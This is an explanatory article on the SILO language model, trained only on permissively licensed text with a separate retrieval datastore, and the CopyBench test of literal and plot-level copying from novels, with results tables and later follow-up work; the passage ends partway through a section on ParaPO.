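# SILO and CopyBench: Hannaneh Hajishirzi's coauthored work on copyright risk in language models

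## Why training text raises copyright questions, and what the two papers address

Language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, need an enormous amount of writing to learn from, and much of it belongs to people who never agreed to its use. SILO and CopyBench are two research projects on the resulting copyright risk, both coauthored by the computer scientist Hannaneh Hajishirzi. SILO, which appeared in August 2023, is a language model trained only on text that is in the public domain or under permissive licences. It looks up riskier material, such as recent novels and news, in a separate store. CopyBench, from July 2024, tests how much of the wording, plots and characters of copyrighted novels a model reproduces.

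### How a language model learns

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. SILO has about 1.3 billion of them. They begin as random values, so the model's first predictions are useless. Training software then takes a passage from the training text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. For example, an untrained model gives "Ishmael" almost no probability after "Call me" in the first sentence of *Moby-Dick*, and each pass over the sentence raises that probability a little. Repeating these small corrections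 over billions of tokens teaches a model spelling, grammar and a good deal of information about the world. SILO's training collection, the Open License Corpus, holds 228 billion tokens, while the largest models of the time were trained on trillions.

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts a text with a figure called perplexity, where lower is better. For a text of N tokens, with p₁ to p_N the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred, the formula is

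perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability each time. Perplexity is most informative on text the model was not trained on, because a model can score very well on a passage it has memorized.

Memorization is a model's retention of specific training text. Next-token training does not separate learning English from learning a particular page of English, because both make the next token easier to predict. A model that has seen the opening of *Moby-Dick* hundreds of times will put nearly all its probability on "Ishmael" after "Call me", and then on each token that follows in the book. That novel is long out of copyright, but training works the same way on a novel published last year. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues,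 2024) calls memorization the root cause of copying by language models. The passage stays in the parameters in some form, and a suitable prompt can bring it out. Earlier research reviewed in the paper links the amount of memorization to model size and passage length, among other things. Most of that research tested whether a model would continue a passage in its original context, and it used base models, which are trained only to predict text and not tuned to follow instructions. Those tests differ from ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as asking it for a new story.

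Memorized text is also hard to get rid of. One training step replaces the parameters θ with

θ − η · g(x, θ),

where x is the passage, η is a small step size, and g is the correction that the software computes from the passage and from the parameters as they stand at that moment. Every later step therefore starts from parameters that x has already altered. Subtracting the correction for x at the end does not produce the model that would have existed without x, because all the later corrections would have come out differently too. The sure remedy is to train again from the beginning with the document left out, which for a large model is very expensive.

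Some methods that need less computation estimate which training documents contributed to a given output, and others try to remove the effect of chosen documents on the parameters. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) object in *SILO Language Models* that neither kind comes with a guarantee and that both are hard to apply at scale. They conclude that developers should be cautious about what data they train the parameters on, since nobody can reliably remove or trace its influence afterwards.

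### Collection, training and output

A developer can infringe copyright at three points, and the arguments about each are different.

Training a language model starts with collecting text, which means making copies. The text usually combines pages from a web-crawling service such as Common Crawl with chosen sources such as Wikipedia, book collections and the code site GitHub. Many of the works carry restrictive licences, and Min and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most training efforts ignored the applicable copyright rules. The Pile, a widely used collection, includes Books3, a set of books mostly under copyright or restrictive licence.

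Training is a separate act from collecting the copies. The software reads them and derives the model's parameters from them. A developer who bought every book lawfully might still face the question of whether the purchase covered training. Memorization complicates this, because a model that can reproduce a chapter must contain it in some form, even though no one could find it by inspecting the parameters.

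Output is the text that a model writes for its users. It may closely resemble a copyrighted work, and the user may not know that it does.

SILO addresses collection and training. Its design determines which text shapes the parameters and where the developer keeps the rest. The developer still collects risky text, since the separate store contains copies of it, and Min and colleagues say that the model does not remove legal risk on its own. They take no side in the legal debate and say they aim to find out whether technology for managing the risk is feasible. CopyBench addresses output. Chen and colleagues point out that collection and training may infringe even when the output does not, so a model could show no copying on their test and still have been trained on books that its developer had no right to download.

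### What copyright protects

Copyright covers the particular way an author expresses something, while facts and ideas are generally free for anyone to use. A historian who writes about a siege can claim copyright in the sentences that recount it, but not in its date. US law also allows more copying from a mainly factual work than from a creative one, a point for which Chen and colleagues cite the 1991 Supreme Court decision *Feist*. They therefore count it as a benefit when a language model learns facts from its training text and uses them. The difficulty is that a model learns both the facts and the sentences by the same process.

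US courts use the substantial similarity test to decide whether a work takes too much of another's protected expression. Word-for-word copying on a large scale is the clearest case, but the test has never been limited to literal text. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 case that US courts still follow, the court reasoned that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The court also observed that one can restate any story more and more generally by leaving out more of what happens. Someone might retell a novel about a school for wizards scene by scene, reduce it to a plot outline, or reduce it further to the idea that wizards go to school. Any novelist may use that idea, but a close retelling of the scenes can infringe even if every sentence is new. Where the line falls between the two depends on the works, not on a formula.

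In 1945, the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee suggested that copyright protects a story's pattern, meaning the order of events and how the characters' interactions develop. CopyBench draws on this line of thought when it tests for non-literal copying, which means reproducing a source's events or characters in different words. Literal copying means reproducing the source word for word or nearly so.

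Neither is the same as plagiarism, which is a failure to give credit, including for ideas, and is mainly an offence against academic ethics. Paraphrasing another writer's facts without acknowledgement may be plagiarism without infringing copyright. Reprinting three chapters may be infringement even if the author is credited. Chen and colleagues make this distinction because earlier researchers had tested language models for plagiarism, and those results do not carry over to copyright.

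Even substantial copying can be lawful in the United States under fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. Courts weigh together whether the use is commercial, whether the original is factual or creative, how much of it the user took, and how the use affects the original's market or value. A transformative use, meaning one that adds new expression and changes the original's meaning or message, is more likely to qualify. Fair use is a defence decided on the facts of each case, so a developer who relies on it cannot be certain beforehand that it will succeed. The doctrine also does not apply everywhere, because copyright law differs from country to country. Min and colleagues give the example of old books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, which are in the public domain in the United States but may still be in copyright elsewhere.

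### The right to erasure

European data protection law gives people a different kind of claim, which can cover text they did not write. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, governs personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Min and colleagues give the example of a line from a medical record about a patient who lives with his wife and two daughters. The patient did not write the line and has no copyright in it, but he has an interest in who holds it.

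They summarise the regulation as requiring organisations to obtain consent before processing someone's data, be open about the processing, keep the data secure, and let people see, correct and erase their data. This slightly overstates the need for consent, which is one of several legal grounds for processing. The right to erasure is also conditional. It applies, for instance, when an organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.

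A record can be erased from an ordinary database by deleting it, but its influence is hard to remove from a model once it has helped to shape the parameters. Full compliance could mean retraining the model each time somebody asks for erasure. How the regulation applies to training was still in dispute when Min and colleagues wrote. Opt-outs, in which data owners withdraw their text from use by a model, are difficult for the same reason, whether the owners are concerned about privacy or copyright or simply don't want their text used.

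### The papers and their authors

*SILO Language Models* appeared online on 8 August 2023 and then at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Sewon Min and Suchin Gururangan contributed equally as lead authors, with Eric Wallace, Weijia Shi, Hajishirzi, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer as coauthors. All were at the University of Washington except Wallace, who was at the University of California, Berkeley.

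CopyBench followed in July 2024 and appeared at that year's conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Its authors are Tong Chen, Akari Asai, Niloofar Mireshghallah, Min, James Grimmelmann, Yejin Choi, Hajishirzi, Zettlemoyer and Pang Wei Koh. Grimmelmann is a legal scholar at Cornell University, and the rest were at the University of Washington.

The two papers share three authors, Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer. Min was then a doctoral student, and Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer co-supervised Min's dissertation, *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (2024). Zettlemoyer's University of Washington page lists Min as an assistant professor at Berkeley.

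Hajishirzi grew up in Iran, studied at Sharif University of Technology and took a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to a 2024 profile by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, she has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2014 and joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, in 2018. Both papers list these two affiliations. At Ai2 she helped lead OLMo, a series of language models that the institute releases with their training data and code, and Tulu, a series of existing models trained further to follow instructions. In March 2026 GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that she was expected to move to Microsoft and keep her university post. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire in May that the group from Ai2 had joined the company's Superintelligence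 team, under Mustafa Suleyman. Her university page, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, lists a new generation of language models that retrieve text as they run among her research aims, and SILO is part of that work.

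## SILO: permissive text in the parameters, riskier text in a removable datastore

SILO's datastore, a separate store of riskier text, is useful only if a model trained on permissive text alone performs poorly, so Min and colleagues tested that first.

### The Open License Corpus

The Open License Corpus (OLC) combines 17 sources, which Min and colleagues sorted into three classes by licence. The first is public-domain text, which carries no restrictions because its copyright has expired or its creator gave up the rights. The second is material under permissive software licences such as MIT, Apache and BSD, which typically require little more than including a copy of the licence. It is mostly code from GitHub but also includes mathematics problems and online discussions. The third is material under attribution licences, which let anyone use a work if they credit its creator. It includes Wikipedia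 and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. All other text counts as high-risk, including web pages with no clear licence.

A journalist who quotes Wikipedia can credit it with a link, but it is much less clear what credit would mean for a language model, because all its training text helps shape the parameters behind every sentence. On one strict reading of the attribution requirement, each output would need a full list of the sources that contributed heavily to it. Min and colleagues therefore left text whose license requires attribution out of their main experiments, although they also trained a model that includes it.

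The classes add up to three nested training sets. The table compares them with the Pile, in billions of tokens.

| Kind of text | Public domain | Plus software licences | Plus attribution licences | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 27.1 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 30.8 |
| Code | 0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 32.6 |
| Conversation | 0 | 5.9 | 27.2 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Science | 1.2 | 1.2 | 71.5 | 86.0 |
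| Books | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 47.1 |
| News | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | no separate category |
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0 | 37.0 | 12.1 |
| Other web pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.1 |
| Total | 31.4 | 99.6 | 228.3 | 331.9 |

Legal text makes up 86% of the smallest set, and code makes up 59% of the middle set, which Min and colleagues used for their main datastore experiments. Even the full corpus has few books, all of them old, and almost no news.

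Some of the licence labels are also doubtful. OLC treats posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, as MIT-licensed, but Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) say in *The Common Pile v0.1*, which describes a later and larger corpus, that these posts have no open licence. They warn of "license laundering", which means passing on someone else's work under a licence one had no right to grant. The Hacker News posts are in the middle set, so SILO's main model was trained on them. Min and colleagues did caution that OLC is not safe for every use, and advised users to consult a lawyer.

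### The models without a datastore

Min and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set, going over the text more than once. They compared these models with Pythia-1.4B, from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia took a similar amount of computation to train, but its training data, the Pile, is mostly high-risk text. They measured each model's perplexity on 14 kinds of text kept out of SILO's training.

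On court opinions, the middle SILO model scored 5.7 and Pythia 5.6, where lower is better. SILO was slightly ahead on out-of-copyright books, at 12.5 against 13.1. Pythia was well ahead on the more recent books in Books3 (12.6 against 19.3) and further ahead on news (12.0 against 23.3). Across all 14 kinds of text, the SILO model averaged 17.3 and Pythia 11.4.

More permissive text did little to fix this. The largest training set is more than twice the size of the middle one, but it lowered the average only to 16.0. The biggest gain was on Wikipedia, which the largest set contains, while Books3 moved only from 19.3 to 18.6. Min and colleagues also measured how many words and word pairs each kind of test text shared with OLC. SILO tended to fall further behind Pythia on text that shared less, with a correlation of −0.72 between the overlap and the gap.

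The amount of training text still mattered. When Min and colleagues removed the source code from the middle set, perplexity on philosophy papers rose from 24.2 to 36.4, although code and philosophy have little in common. They attributed the rise mostly to the loss of more than half the training text.

### How kNN-LM works

SILO's main method for using its datastore comes from *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), by Khandelwal, Levy, Zettlemoyer and colleagues. They trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and let it search a datastore of 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. If searching text can work as well as training on it, a developer may not need to train on the riskiest text.

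The method, called kNN-LM for "k nearest neighbours", starts by running the trained model once over the stored text. For each token, the program saves the token and a vector that the model computes to represent the words before it. In SILO, each vector is a list of 2,048 numbers. This process does not change the model's parameters, so deleting an entry later removes its influence completely. Min and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter novels.

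When the model runs, it computes the same kind of vector for the text so far, and the program finds the k stored vectors closest to it. In SILO, k ranged from 128 to 32,768. The search can match passages that share few words. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", which tend to be followed by the same words.

Each neighbour then counts towards the token that followed it, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

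weight = exp(−distance / temperature).

The program adds up the weights for each token and divides by the total, which gives a set of probabilities. Khandelwal and colleagues used no temperature, which is the same as setting it to 1. SILO adds one because it works with compressed vectors, which do not preserve the scale of the distances. (The first online version of the SILO paper prints this formula without the exponential, which would give the most distant neighbours the most weight. The conference version has it.)

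Finally, the program mixes these probabilities with the model's own:

final probability = w × retrieval probability + (1 − w) × model probability,

where w is the weight on retrieval.

Suppose the text so far is about an escape from a wizards' prison, and the three nearest neighbours continue with "Azkaban", "Azkaban" and "London", at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so "Azkaban" gets a retrieval probability of 0.91. If the model alone gave "Azkaban" a probability of 0.01 and w is 0.2, the final probability is 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.19. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal, so at 10 the retrieval probability of "Azkaban" would be 0.70.

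Mixing also lowers the probability of the right token when that token is not among the neighbours. The probability falls by the share given to retrieval, so a 20% share would lower it from 0.50 to 0.40.

The SILO paper is unclear about whether λ is the weight on the model or on retrieval. Its formula applies λ to the model's probability, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues apply it to retrieval. The values that Min and colleagues list make more sense if λ is the weight on retrieval, since it is 0.7 for news and clinical notes, where the datastore helped a great deal, and 0.2 for Books3, where it helped least. Retrieval would then get 70% of the weight in each prediction on news and 20% on books.

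Min and colleagues also tried a simpler method, putting retrieved text in the prompt. The program cuts the stored text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, finds the block whose words best match the current text, and places it before that text. This is faster, and it works even when the developer can't see the model's probabilities. But the retrieved text affects the output only through the model, and a model trained on court opinions and code may make poor use of a page from a novel.

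### Results with a datastore

Min and colleagues tested the middle model on eight kinds of text that OLC covers poorly or not at all. The table gives perplexities and, in the last column, the share of SILO's original gap with Pythia that kNN-LM closed.

| Test text | SILO alone | SILO with kNN-LM | SILO with retrieved text in the prompt | Pythia alone | Gap closed by kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
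| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books3 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 | 91% |

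The paper's claim that the datastore closes 90% of the gap comes from the averages in the last row. The arithmetic is right, but the figure makes the method look better than it is, because large wins on news and clinical notes offset shortfalls elsewhere. SILO still trails Pythia on grant abstracts, Wikipedia, Books3 and Amazon reviews. On those four together, kNN-LM closes about 55% of the gap. It helps least on books, which are central to several authors' lawsuits against AI companies.

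The Enron datastore held only 45 million tokens and the Books3 one about a billion, so datastore size does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that emails and news reports repeat each other, while novels mostly do not. Khandelwal and colleagues found that kNN-LM helps most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. In one of SILO's examples, an Enron email about a television interview matched an earlier email that announced a different interview in almost the same words.

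The experiment favours SILO partly because each datastore held the same kind of text as the test. For example, the program searched Enron emails to predict other Enron emails. A real service would not know in advance what its users would write about, and Min and colleagues left a single datastore for all subjects to future work. The choice of text matters a good deal. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested kNN-LM on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A datastore that included Wikipedia text lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74, while one of mathematics textbooks raised it to 11.33.

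Second, Pythia had no datastore in the main comparison. When Min and colleagues gave it one, it improved too and stayed ahead of SILO. On a separate sample of news, for example, putting retrieved text in the prompt lowered Pythia's score from 10.9 to 8.2 and SILO's from 21.3 to 14.8.

To locate SILO's remaining weakness, Min and colleagues substituted Pythia for SILO's own model in one of its two roles at a time. Using Pythia to compute the search vectors made little difference, but using it for the model's own next-token predictions helped much more. A model trained on a narrow range of text can apparently still identify similar passages, but it predicts unfamiliar text badly when the datastore does not supply the right token.

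Min and colleagues suggest that a larger datastore could close the remaining gap with Pythia, since perplexity fell steadily as they added text. On Wikipedia, each doubling of the datastore lowered perplexity by roughly 0.6 points, and it reached 14.2 at about a billion tokens. Pythia scored 9.0 on the same data. At that rate, SILO would need eight or nine more doublings to match Pythia, or several hundred billion tokens, but the Pile's whole Wikipedia section has only 12 billion. Most of the extra text would have to come from elsewhere, and it might not help as much.

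Min and colleagues also tested SILO on ten classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. The datastore raised SILO's average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, just above Pythia's 70.8%. Six of the ten tasks involve judging reviews, and for these the datastore held other reviews. On the one task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.2%.

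kNN-LM is slow because the program must search the datastore for every token. SILO alone processed 1,829 tokens a second on a single graphics card, but only 32 with kNN-LM and 410 million stored tokens. Putting retrieved text in the prompt instead raised that to 479 with a datastore of the same size. Min and colleagues note that their machine had a very slow disk, which hurt the speed of both retrieval methods. A rougher search speeds up kNN-LM. With a billion stored tokens, the fastest setting reached 71 tokens a second and raised perplexity only from 14.2 to 14.6.

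### Whether lower perplexity makes a better model

Most people use language models to write new text or answer questions, and a model with low perplexity may still do either badly. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023), published three months before SILO, found that kNN-LM can lower perplexity without improving the writing. Wang, Song and colleagues used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with a datastore of Wikipedia articles, which cut perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They had the model continue 5,000 passages with and without the datastore, and automatic measures of quality showed no consistent improvement. Three professional editors and English teachers compared pairs of continuations and preferred the one written without the datastore 51% of the time.

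Wang and colleagues traced this to the mixing, which improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens. The gains on those tokens were large enough to lower overall perplexity, but in a long passage the small losses on the others cancelled them out. The search also became less reliable as the passage grew, because its queries came from text the model had written. Their model had already trained on the text in its datastore, so retrieval had less to add than it does for SILO. The result may therefore not fully apply to SILO. Still, SILO's own experiments did not test the quality of its writing.

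Geng and colleagues name SILO as an example of the approach they examined. They added datastores to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. kNN-LM usually helped a little on tasks that mostly need pattern matching, such as judging reviews, but usually hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning. Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general datastore and to 13.5% with the mathematics textbooks. Most of the other losses were under a percentage point.

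For example, one question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Answering it required combining two passages, but the search found only actors from *Stargate SG-1*. Even when Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, accuracy with Llama 3 on questions of this kind rose only from 25% to 50%.

They conclude that kNN-LM may be useful where training data is limited but does not make up for poor training data. Their models had all trained on far broader text than SILO, so SILO has more to gain from a datastore. Still, the experiments weaken the case that a good enough datastore would let a narrowly trained model match a broadly trained one at everything. Most of SILO's classification tasks were the kind that kNN-LM does well on.

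### Larger openly licensed corpora

SILO's case for a datastore also rests on the claim that permissive text is too narrow to train a good general model. Kandpal and colleagues weakened that claim in June 2025 with the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It is 7.6 terabytes, compared with 0.85 for OLC. It has far more patent text than OLC, and it adds web pages from sites the team checked by hand and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. It also includes attribution-licensed text, which SILO's main model was not trained on.

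Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat the OLC model on all seven benchmarks and the Pile model on five. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the Common Pile model scored 38.0%, compared with 33.1% for the OLC model, 37.0% for the Pile model and 38.0% for a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, the Common Pile model scored 39.9% and the FineWeb model 48.2%. Earlier work that Kandpal and colleagues cite links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile.

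The same strengths and weaknesses appeared at a larger scale. Comma v0.1-1T, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile, averaged 54.7% over eleven benchmarks. Meta's original Llama model of the same size, trained on a similar amount of mostly unlicensed text, averaged 53.4%. Comma was much better at code but worse on HellaSwag, where it scored 62.6% to Llama's 76.2%.

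The finding that permissive text alone is too narrow therefore holds for OLC but no longer for openly licensed text in general, at least at the scale of the first Llama models. Going much beyond that scale would take more openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues already had to repeat many sources six times to reach a trillion tokens, and they repeated some up to 16 times to train a second model on two trillion. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3% on the same eleven benchmarks.

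Recent novels and news are still a problem. The books in the Common Pile are mainly works published before 1929, academic titles and textbooks, and its dedicated news collection is less than half a gigabyte. None of the benchmarks measures how well Comma predicts a new novel or a news report. Without a datastore, SILO's model was well behind Pythia on both kinds of text.

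## CopyBench: measuring copied words, plots and characters

Openly licensed text includes few recent novels, so a developer who wants a model to write modern fiction well has a reason to train it on copyrighted ones. CopyBench tests such models for copied wording and, separately, for copied plots and characters.

### The test for copied wording

Chen and colleagues took 758 passages from 16 popular novels that are still in copyright. To avoid publishing more copyrighted text, they drew on an existing dataset of books that ChatGPT's training data probably included. A model continues each passage from its first 200 words, and a program compares the result with the book's next 50 words. Each passage has three differently worded prompts, for a total of 2,274, so that the results don't depend on a single phrasing.

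The comparison uses a measure called ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. When both texts are 50 words long,

ROUGE-L = (number of words in the longest shared sequence) / 50.

CopyBench counts a continuation as literal copying if it scores above 0.8, meaning that more than 40 of the 50 words match in order. Text with small changes can still count. In one example, Llama2-70B replaced a few phrases in a salesman's speech and still scored 0.83. But the test misses shorter copying. Another continuation reproduced about 25 words of a Harry Potter scene exactly before departing from the book, and scored only 0.61.

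The threshold is about as strict as the usual standard in memorization research. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives that standard as at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, of exact or nearly exact text. A shorter match may be a common phrase or text repeated from the prompt.

### The test for copied plots and characters

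To measure non-literal copying, Chen and colleagues used 118 novels covered by CliffsNotes, a series of study guides with human-written plot summaries. GPT-4 listed about 20 main events and an average of nine characters from each summary. The first five events of each novel serve as story openings, and each opening has three prompt wordings, for a total of 1,770 prompts.

In every prompt, the user asks for an original story of about 500 words. In two of the three wordings, the user also asks for a story distinct from existing copyrighted novels, so a model that retells the book is not following the request.

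A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, then checks the story for each event on the list. A program searches the story for the characters' names, excluding any that appear in the opening. The thresholds are five events for event copying and three characters for character copying.

The paper illustrates these rules with examples from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In one opening, Atticus Finch is to defend Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of raping a white woman. In the model's story, Atticus takes the case in a prejudiced town and loses, and Tom dies trying to escape from prison. The story scores four events and no new characters, so CopyBench does not count it as copying, although anyone who knows the novel would recognise it. Another story begins with Scout's childhood in Maycomb and mentions Atticus, Jem, Dill and Tom. It scores only one event but four characters, so it counts as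 copying. A third story, from the same opening as the second, turns into a horror tale set in 2015 and scores zero on both.

CopyBench excludes characters named in the prompt but apparently not events. One of the first story's four events, Atticus's decision to defend Tom, was already in the prompt.

To check the automatic scores, Chen and colleagues had people read 82 stories and mark the events and characters they found. The readers agreed with 68% of the events that the program detected (its precision), and the program found 87% of the events that the readers marked (its recall). These figures imply that the program counted about 28% more events than the readers did. CopyBench's rates of event copying are therefore probably too high, because some stories reach five events only through false detections. The size of the error across all 1,770 prompts is uncertain, since the team chose the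 82 stories to cover a wide range of scores. Character detection was much more accurate, with 93% precision and 95% recall.

The team also did not run the test on novels that could not have been in the models' training data, which makes low rates of non-literal copying hard to interpret. Some matches may be coincidence or reasonable guesswork. For example, the character list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes a Tom, a Jack and a Bob, and a story that opens with a lawyer taking a case is quite likely to contain a trial.

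CopyBench also measures whether a model is still useful, since one that wrote nonsense would copy very little. For fact recall, the model answers 589 questions about the 16 novels, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one. For example, "Dumbledore" scores 67 when the correct answer is "Albus Dumbledore". Another language model rates the writing's fluency from 1 to 5.

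### Results for the 2024 models

The table gives the percentage of outputs that CopyBench counted as copying, along with the fact-recall score.

| Model | Literal | Events | Characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama2-70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 36.1 |
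| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 41.9 |

(The paper's abstract and text give slightly different figures in places. These come from its main results table.)

Larger models copied far more. From the smaller Llama3 model to the larger one, literal copying rose from 0.2% to 10.5% and event copying from 2.3% to 6.9%. Character copying, in which a story uses at least three of the novel's other characters, rose from 4.5% to 15.6%. The smaller model almost never reproduced a passage, so a test of wording alone would have missed its copying of characters.

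GPT-4-Turbo copied less wording than GPT-3.5-Turbo but more events and characters. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing these OpenAI models directly with the Llama models, because OpenAI may have added protections against copying that outsiders cannot see. Such protections may reduce copying of exact text but not of plots.

Among the Llama models, those that copied more also answered more questions about the books correctly. That makes it harder to reduce copying without also reducing what the models know about the books.

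### Instruction tuning, system prompts and MemFree

Chen and colleagues tested three possible remedies. The table shows how each affected Llama3-70B.

| Version of Llama3-70B | Literal | Events | Characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Instruction-tuned by Meta | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |
| With a system prompt against copying | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 39.9 |
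| With MemFree decoding | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |

Instruction tuning, which further trains a base model to follow requests, was the only method that greatly reduced all three kinds of copying. It did the same for Llama2-70B, where event copying fell from 4.0% to 0.7% in Meta's chat version. Both tuned models also lost about a quarter or more of their fact-recall score. Meta did not release the tuning data, so outside researchers can't tell what reduced the copying.

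Models tuned on public data did less well. One version of Tulu 2, from Hajishirzi's own group, was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. At 70 billion parameters, this version reduced event copying only from 4.0% to 2.1%, though it kept nearly all its fact recall. At 13 billion, event copying rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from about 5 stories in 1,770 to about 27. These numbers are small, but the increase suggests that tuning can make copying worse. The tuned model's stories were also more fluent (4.2 against 3.0), and a more coherent story may have room for more of the plot.

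A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's request. Here it told the model not to copy from copyrighted works in any form. It had little consistent effect on the base models, which is unsurprising since they weren't trained to follow instructions. But in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 without DPO, each kind of copying fell by a little over a quarter.

MemFree, a method by Ippolito and colleagues, checks each token before the model outputs it and rejects any that would complete a sequence of n tokens found in a protected text. The model then has to use another token. If n is four and a protected book contains "the boy who lived", for example, MemFree would reject "lived" after "the boy who". The method nearly eliminated literal copying without reducing fact recall, but it did not reduce the copying of plots, because a retelling in new words does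 not trigger the check.

The MemFree result also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the program's list of protected text contained the test passages. A developer would need such a list for every protected book. He, Hayase and colleagues (*Anchored Decoding*, 2026) tested a more realistic version on CopyBench's 16 novels with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. For each prompt, the program searched a collection of books and blocked only the wording of the best-matching passage. They aimed to close 75% of the gap in literal copying between each model and a "safe" model trained on openly licensed text. MemFree reached this target in one of six pairings of a large model with a safe one, and a system prompt reached it in none.

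Their own method reached the target in all six. It runs the two models together and combines their next-token probabilities:

combined probability ∝ (safe probability)^a × (large model's probability)^(1−a),

where a is between 0 and 1. At each step the program uses the smallest a that keeps the combined probabilities within a set distance of the safe model's. When the large model is reciting a memorized passage, it is very confident of a token that the safe model finds unlikely, so a rises and the safe model has more influence. The distances add up to a fixed limit over the whole text, which gives a mathematical bound on how far the output can depart from what the safe model would write.

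The safe models were trained on the Common Pile, so the method is another use for the training on permissively licensed text that SILO began. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and Llama 3.1 70B, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone. The bound does not rule out copying, and He and colleagues warn that the method may suppress rare facts that only the large model can supply.

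### ParaPO

MemFree blocks copied text as the model generates it. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to avoid producing it. Tong Chen was the first author of both *ParaPO* and CopyBench, and Hajishirzi coauthored them.

ParaPO, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, begins by finding text that a model has memorized. The team gave the model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. A larger model paraphrased each one. The team then used DPO to make the paraphrase more likely than the original. For a memorized passage x and its paraphrase y, training reduces

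loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − log(p(x)/p₀(x))]),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model as it was before, β is 0.1, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the paraphrase and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.63.

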